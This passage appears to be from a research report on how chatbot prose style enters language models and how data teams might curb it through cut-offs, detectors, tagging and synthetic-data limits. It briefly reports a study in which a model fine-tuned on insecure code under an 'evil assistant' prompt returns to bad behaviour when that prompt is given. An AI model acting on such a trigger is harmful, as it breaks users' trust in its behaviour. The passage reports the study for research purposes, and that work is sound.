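Suppose one base model answers questions in the stock style 10% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. If ordinary post-training raises these rates to 85% and 88%, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3, so the persistence is 3 ÷ 30, or 0.1. Both assistants would usually answer in the stock style, but their pretraining would have contributed little to that.

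Ordinary post-training could therefore hide an inherited difference by pushing every model towards the same style. The experiment needs a second version in which post-training aims to remove the style, perhaps by using human-written answers and raters who mark down stock phrasing. If the two models ended up at 2% and 20%, the persistence would be 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6, and that would be evidence of entrenchment. Training the models further on unrelated text would then show whether the style comes back.

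In the closest published study, *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text mixed with model-written solutions. The solutions came in three recognisable formats: one kind of code written by GPT-3.5, another kind by Mixtral, and ordinary prose by Llama 3.1. The researchers varied the amounts, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

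The models Zhao and colleagues trained nearly always settled on a single format, often within one pass through the training questions, but it wasn't always the format they had used most at the start. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in Mixtral's format and 28% in GPT-3.5's, and ended up using GPT-3.5's almost exclusively. When the amount of Mixtral text in pretraining was doubled, the model started with a similar split but settled on Mixtral's format, and its accuracy fell. The final format therefore depended on the pretraining mix in a way that couldn't be predicted from the base model's answers.

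During reinforcement learning, even details unrelated to correctness became uniform. A model pretrained only on GPT-3.5's solutions had used two kinds of quotation mark in its code comments, but it settled on one. A stylistic habit could spread in the same way if it happened to accompany correct answers.

The choice also depended on the size of the model. A one-billion-parameter model trained on all three formats came to prefer prose, although prose had been its least common format at the start. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some of the variety without reducing accuracy much. These results fit the idea that post-training amplifies a pattern already in the pretraining text, but it is hard to predict which one. The results come from small models solving school mathematics. Every mixture in the main comparisons also contained model-written solutions, so the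 comparisons can't show what a model trained without them would have done.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, pretrained a model on English text from before 1931, which almost completely rules out chatbot prose, though a little later text slipped through. They first post-trained it on example conversations made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used preference optimisation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Despite the clean pretraining data, an earlier, smaller version came out of training with AI feedback "speaking in listicles". Old reference books also contain lists, so the judge may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

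The team also trained a second model with the same architecture and compute on modern web pages, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers for controlled comparisons. Anyone could give both base models the same post-training and compare their style. But the two differ by almost a century of human writing as well as by their exposure to chatbot text, so a difference in style would be hard to interpret. A model trained on web pages from before ChatGPT would be a better comparison for the modern one.

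A large laboratory could probably afford the full experiment. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, each model would cost $50,000, and two models at each of the four shares would cost $400,000. A cheaper version could start from one shared model and vary only the last tenth of its training. That would test the effect of example answers added late, but not the effect of chatbot text spread through the whole web crawl.

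## What can data curation do about it?

Data teams have to choose training text for the next model without the results of such an experiment. They can keep more old human text, remove or label model-written text, and change how they generate the model-written text they produce themselves. Researchers have mostly judged these options by loss and test scores, so the evidence about style is often indirect.

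### Older human text and date cut-offs

Text saved before ChatGPT's release is the safest source, and there is a lot of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) draws on a collection of Common Crawl text from before 2023 that contains 240 trillion tokens, twelve times the size of Trinity Large's training mixture. Much of it is repetitive or badly written, so the usable part is far smaller.

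The way a team removes duplicates affects which old pages survive. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes how the company built the dataset of that name, reports an attempt to deduplicate all the web crawls together. In one crawl from 2013, this kept only 10% of the text, and that 10% made worse training data than the 90% removed. The surviving pages contained far more adverts and keyword lists, likely in part because good pages stay online for years and so have copies in other crawls. Deduplicating each crawl separately produced better models and left 20 trillion tokens.

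A date cut-off excludes everything that a crawler captured after a chosen day. The capture date is more reliable than the date on the page itself, which is often missing and can be wrong. Working back from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimate gives these shares for three possible cut-offs:

| Common Crawl snapshot | Pages with AI-written or AI-edited text |
| --- | --- |
| February 2023 | About 2% |
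| January 2025 | About 11% |
| August 2026 | About 24% |

Moving the cut-off from February 2023 to January 2025 would add almost two years of news, but about one page in nine in the newest snapshot would contain AI text.

A team could also set different cut-off dates for different sites. In early 2024, AI text appeared on 7.0% of .com pages but only 2.1% of .edu pages and 2.5% of .gov pages. A later cut-off for .edu and .gov pages would include recent facts with little chatbot prose. It would also tilt the recent text towards official writing, which is itself formal and heavily structured.

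The main drawback of any cut-off is that the model learns nothing from the web about what happened afterwards, and this drawback grows every year. The Allen Institute used web data from after ChatGPT's release. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from mid-2013 to late 2024.

### Filtering with a detector

A detector lets a team keep recent text and remove only what looks model-written. Suppose that models wrote a share m of the documents, and that the detector catches a share c of those and wrongly removes a share f of the human ones. The model-written share of what remains is:

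m × (1 − c) ÷ [m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × (1 − f)]

For example, take 10,000 documents, of which models wrote 3,500:

| Model-written text caught | Human text wrongly removed | Model-written documents left | Human documents left | Model-written share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1% | 350 | 6,435 | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 350 | 5,850 | 6% |
| 60% | 1% | 1,400 | 6,435 | 18% |
| 4% | 1% | 3,360 | 6,435 | 34% |

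The share of model-written text left after filtering depends almost entirely on how much of it the detector catches. Wrongly removing ten times as much human text barely changes that share but deletes 585 more human documents, a loss that a team looking only at the share would miss.

The last row is a realistic worst case. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested "humanised" text, which a program has rewritten to sound less like a model. Both Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the humanised AI rewrites of published abstracts. These misses may matter less for this report's question than they seem to, because if humanised text has lost the stock phrases and layout, the next model can't learn them from it. By the same reasoning, the 5% left in the first row probably contains less of the stock style than the text the detector removed.

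Detectors are also much weaker in some languages. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, Binoculars caught only 15.1% of model-written text on a multilingual benchmark. Suppose models wrote 17% of a non-English collection. Filtering it with a detector that had this catch rate and wrongly removed 1% of the human text would reduce the model-written share only to about 15%.

Running a detector on old snapshots makes little sense because nearly everything it removes is human-written. Open Pangram, for example, would wrongly remove about 4.5% of early English pages.

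A gentler method than removing documents is to use the detector's score to set how often the model trains on each one. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) tested this resampling on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and reports that it prevented collapse in every case. When the pool was half human and half synthetic, training on the resampled data produced better models than training on the human data alone. The study measured performance and resemblance to human samples, but not particular habits such as headings or contrasts.

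### Whose writing the filter removes

AI-text detectors produce more false positives for some writers than for others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that in 2023, detectors labelled more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Asking ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the non-native speakers' essays greatly reduced the errors. A data filter built on those detectors would have discarded many of the original essays and kept the versions ChatGPT had polished.

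Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. Some of the results were:

| Detector | Human documents flagged as AI |
| --- | --- |
| Log-rank | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| MAGE | 16.7% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% |

Professional editing by a native speaker raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's to 7.6%, so the detectors differ in which kind of English they flag more often. The most extreme rates may partly reflect the study's use of one threshold for every detector. Park and colleagues also tested no AI text, and a detector that never flags anything would score 0%. Binoculars did little better than chance on Visokay and colleagues' web pages, so its low rate here is not a good reason to choose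 it.

Commercial detectors, which Park and colleagues did not test, appear to do much better. Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.032% on English by non-native writers, compared with 0.01% overall. These are the company's own figures. Scanning trillions of tokens with a commercial product may also be too expensive.

The error rate also depends on what a team does with doubtful cases. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely labeled human essays "AI". But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less certain results as AI. A strict filter therefore removes far more human writing, while a lenient one keeps documents that are partly AI-written.

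Light editing makes the choice harder, because much new human text has had some help from a model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Removing the flagged abstracts would discard people's research because a model changed a few sentences.

Groups other than second-language writers are probably at risk too. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI, though nobody seems to have measured this as thoroughly as for second-language writers. If a filter removes unusual human styles along with chatbot prose, the remaining text could be less varied than the team expects.

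### Labelling model-written text

A team can also keep model-written text and label it. Each document then begins with a tag that gives its source, and the model learns separate probabilities for the two kinds:

P(text | human tag) and P(text | model tag)

The developer can then ask for the human version instead of the default mixture, while the model may still learn facts from both.

The idea comes from machine translation, where developers often train models on machine-translated sentences. *Multi-Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation Through Multidimensional Tagging* (2021) describes tags that mark whether a training sentence is synthetic or genuine, and its subject area.

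*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tagged pretraining documents with their web domains, such as en.wikipedia.org. Models trained only on tagged text did worse when the tag was missing, so the researchers left the tags off for the last 10% of training.

That last 10% could undo the benefit for style if it contained untagged chatbot prose, because the model would again learn that untagged text may sound like a chatbot. A team would have to reserve this stage for human writing, but this is also when many developers add model-written example answers.

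*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserted a warning marker at random points in documents labeled unsafe, and never in safe ones. When the trained model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations that the model predicts are likely to lead to the marker. A developer could in principle mark chatbot prose in the same way and steer the model away from it.

No one appears to have published a test of whether tags keep the stock assistant style out of untagged output. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments with "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait. The model can then learn to show the trait in response to the request, so training puts less pressure on it to show the trait by default.

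One of two papers called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tried this on simple style traits. The researchers trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, and added a request for brevity to the training prompts. When tested without that request, the model was almost as playful as one trained normally but showed almost none of the brevity. This is encouraging because the request separated two traits that occurred in the same answers.

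The other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), shows that the trait doesn't disappear. A model was trained on insecure code while being told that it was a malicious, evil assistant. It behaved well with an ordinary prompt, but telling it that it was evil easily brought back the bad behaviour, and even a prompt about writing code did so to some extent. A tagged assistant style might likewise return whenever a prompt resembles the tagged documents, and a request to an assistant resembles them closely.

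*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger by giving the special prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait. Clean examples get a wide range of other prompts, including neutral ones and ones that negate the trait. For pretraining, this suggests a team should include plenty of human-written questions and answers without the model tag. Otherwise the model might connect the stock style with answering questions rather than with the tag.

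Another option is to let the model read a passage without training it to write one. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, compared this with labelling. Every token has two roles in training, since the model first learns to predict it and then uses it to predict what follows. The researchers replaced about a tenth of the tokens in human text with plausible but wrong ones chosen by a small language model. They measured the damage as the increase in loss on clean text:

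| Treatment of the wrong tokens | Damage repaired in GPT-2 | Damage repaired in SmolLM2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't train the model to predict them | −13% | −0.3% |
| Mark them as unreliable in the input | 39% | 41% |

Marking worked better because the wrong tokens did the most harm as context for later tokens. But Yuan and colleagues knew exactly which tokens were wrong, and no detector can guarantee that. The result also may not apply to style. A model picks up a phrase like "delve into" largely by learning to predict it, so leaving chatbot prose out of the prediction targets could still make the model use such phrases less, even if it doesn't improve the loss.

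### Limiting the share

If a team can't identify all the accidental chatbot text, it can at least limit how much synthetic text it adds on purpose. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on different mixes of human and synthetic text and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose. Certain word sequences were also too common in the synthetic text. Zhu and colleagues propose starting from human text and changing only some of its tokens, which keeps most of the original wording.

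Kang and colleagues got a more favourable result for rephrased web pages, for which the best share settled at around 30%. A high synthetic share worked less well for larger models than for small ones. Text from generators with more than about 8 billion parameters was not necessarily better for training, so using a stronger generator may not help.

These limits minimise loss, but controlling style could require a much lower limit. In the earlier example, models wrote 10% of the whole corpus but 69% of its question-and-answer passages. To bring that 69% down to 10%, the team would have to cut the model-written share of the corpus to about 0.55%.

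It would make more sense to limit the share of model-written text within each kind of document. A team could keep plenty of rephrased encyclopedia articles but restrict model-written answers to a tenth of question-and-answer text. Finding enough human answers would be difficult, but forums, interviews and old advice columns are obvious places to look.

### Ten prompts, one voice

Teams often try to make synthetic text more varied by changing the prompt, for example by asking one model for a lesson, a dialogue, a news report and seven other formats. This changes the subject and layout, but not the habits that the model has in all ten formats. If the model uses a "not X but Y" contrast in 60% of its documents in each format, 60% of the documents in the combined dataset will contain one.

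Generating training text with ten models instead of one dilutes only the habits they don't share. If one model names a tenth of its heroines Elara and the others never use the name, its share falls to 1% in an equal mix. But if all ten end with a tidy summary, the summaries remain as common as before. Since assistants share much of their style, combining them does more to reduce one model's quirks than to reduce the stock style.

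Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared the two approaches by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 assistants on answers to the same questions. The answers came from a single Llama model, from four models of similar size, or from people. The researchers then measured the perplexity of the new answers for the original Llama model. A value close to 1 means that it could predict nearly every token:

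| Source of the training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on answers from four models prevented the narrowing that answers from one model caused, and the resulting models also predicted human answers better. But going from one model to four closed less than a tenth of the gap between one model and people, or about a fifth when the 70B model learned from the largest generators. The synthetic answers also averaged three times the length of the human ones, whichever models wrote them.

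The single source was always a Llama model, closely related to the student. Training the student only on Qwen's answers, for example, would show whether the benefit came from having several sources or just from using a model other than Llama. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they couldn't isolate diversity from other differences between the sources.

Asking directly for different styles may help more than varying the subject. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write conversations between customers and a travel chatbot, then trained small classifiers on them to recognise what a customer wanted. On real customers' messages, a Llama classifier was right 66.0% of the time after training on conversations from a plain prompt. Varying the topics raised this to 71.5%, and varying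 the customers' style (formal, blunt, full of slang and so on) raised it to 75.1%. Asking for a style from the start usually worked better than rewriting plain conversations.

In another test, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used synthetic examples for only two categories of request and human examples for the rest. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 to 0.38 for those two categories. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the generator's style rather than what the customer meant. A language model could form a similar association in pretraining if nearly all its examples of helpful answers came from one generator.

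The study covers only short customer messages and one generator, so it doesn't show that style instructions can produce human-like essays. A team that wants varied model-written text should check the finished text for repeated stylistic patterns rather than count how many prompts or models it used.

### The case against heavy filtering

Removing all traces of model-written text would discard a lot of useful material, including recent reporting and research that a model only polished. The team would also give up the faster training that Kang and colleagues got when one third of the training data was rephrased text.

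Small amounts of well-chosen synthetic text can even fill gaps in human text. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine grammar tests on which it did worst. In each test, the model should assign a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a slightly different incorrect one. For example, "Only guests whom Maria likes ever arrive early" is correct, but "Guests whom only Maria likes ever arrive early" is not.

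For each test, the researchers replaced 1% of the web text with model-written documents that used the relevant construction. Accuracy improved on eight of the nine tests, in the best case from 20.9% to 69.4%, and overall grammar scores generally held steady or rose slightly. Replacing 1% with random synthetic text did not have this effect, so the improvement came from the chosen constructions.

In one grammar test, about 30 example sentences in the whole corpus raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. The model saw each sentence 20 times over repeated passes through the corpus. The result suggests that a small model can learn a pattern from very few examples, which is good news for targeted synthetic data. An unwanted habit might spread just as easily, although learning to recognise correct grammar is different from learning to prefer a phrase.

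*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* makes a broader case for keeping text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually performed better when trained on unfiltered web text than when trained on the output of any of five quality filters. The training sets were small, at 10 billion tokens or fewer, and the models went through them many times. The experiment suggests that large models can learn from messy human writing, but all the text predated 2023, so it did not test whether they would copy a chatbot's style.

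The most direct comparison of web text from before and after ChatGPT comes from Hugging Face. For each Common Crawl snapshot, the team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters, each on a separate sample of 27 billion tokens, for a total of 192 models. Some snapshots produced much better models than others, and models trained on the last few did particularly well. Seven phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", became much more common in the snapshots after early 2023, but the models' test scores did not drop drastically.

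This is reassuring about models' ability at the levels of contamination common at the time. The newest of these snapshots date from early 2024, when AI text appeared on about 7% of .com pages, compared with 29.5% in August 2026. The team measured test scores, not the models' writing, so it could have missed an increase in words like "delve". There appears to be no later comparison on this scale. Repeating it with newer snapshots and counting phrases in the models' output would be an inexpensive way to learn about style.

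### Checks a team can run

A team can find out where a habit enters by measuring it at every stage of training. It would choose features that current models overuse compared with human text of the same kind, then count them in the pretraining data, the base model's output, the example answers and the assistant's output. The numbers below are invented and give the share of answers to the same kinds of question that contain each feature:

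| Stage | "Not X but Y" | Closing summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human answers from before ChatGPT | 2% | 5% |
| Questions and answers in the pretraining data | 12% | 6% |
| Base model | 12% | 7% |
| Example answers for fine-tuning | 13% | 30% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 31% |
| After preference optimisation | 15% | 70% |

In this example, filtering the pretraining data would help reduce the contrasts but hardly affect the summaries, which come from the example answers and then the ratings. Testing the base model requires at least two kinds of prompt, one that gives it an ordinary page to continue and one that looks like a chat, because a habit may appear only in the second.

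The samples also have to be large enough. With 500 answers per model, chance often produces a difference as large as a rise from 2% to 3%. With 5,000, that rise is about three times the standard error, so it is hard to dismiss as chance.

The next check is what the reward favours. Before training begins, a team can test headings, hedges and summaries in the way OpenAI tested goblins. An editor could prepare two versions of each answer that differ only in the feature. If the reward is higher by d on average, the formula for preference training given earlier implies:

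new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(d ÷ λ)

If the penalty weight λ is 0.05 and a closing summary raises the reward by only 0.1, the odds that an answer includes one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If 2% of answers had a closing summary before, about 13% would have one afterward.

Quality filters need the same audit, because many now rely on a model's ratings. To build a more educational version of FineWeb, Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B rate about 500,000 pages and trained a classifier on the ratings. The classifier removed 92% of the collection. If the rating model gives higher scores to prose like its own, such a filter could raise the share of assistant-like text while appearing to improve quality.

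Schaffelder and Gatt found a strong preference for model-written text when they gave Llama judges pairs of news summaries, drawn from four models and one human writer per article. Llama 3.1 70B scored the models' summaries 0.62 higher on average than the human ones. The largest gap possible in this design is 0.625, so the judge almost never favoured the human summary. The human summaries may have been worse, so a team should also ask human readers to judge them. Fine-tuning on human answers removed the preference in the 8B judge, but only reduced the gap to about 0.50 in the 70B judge.
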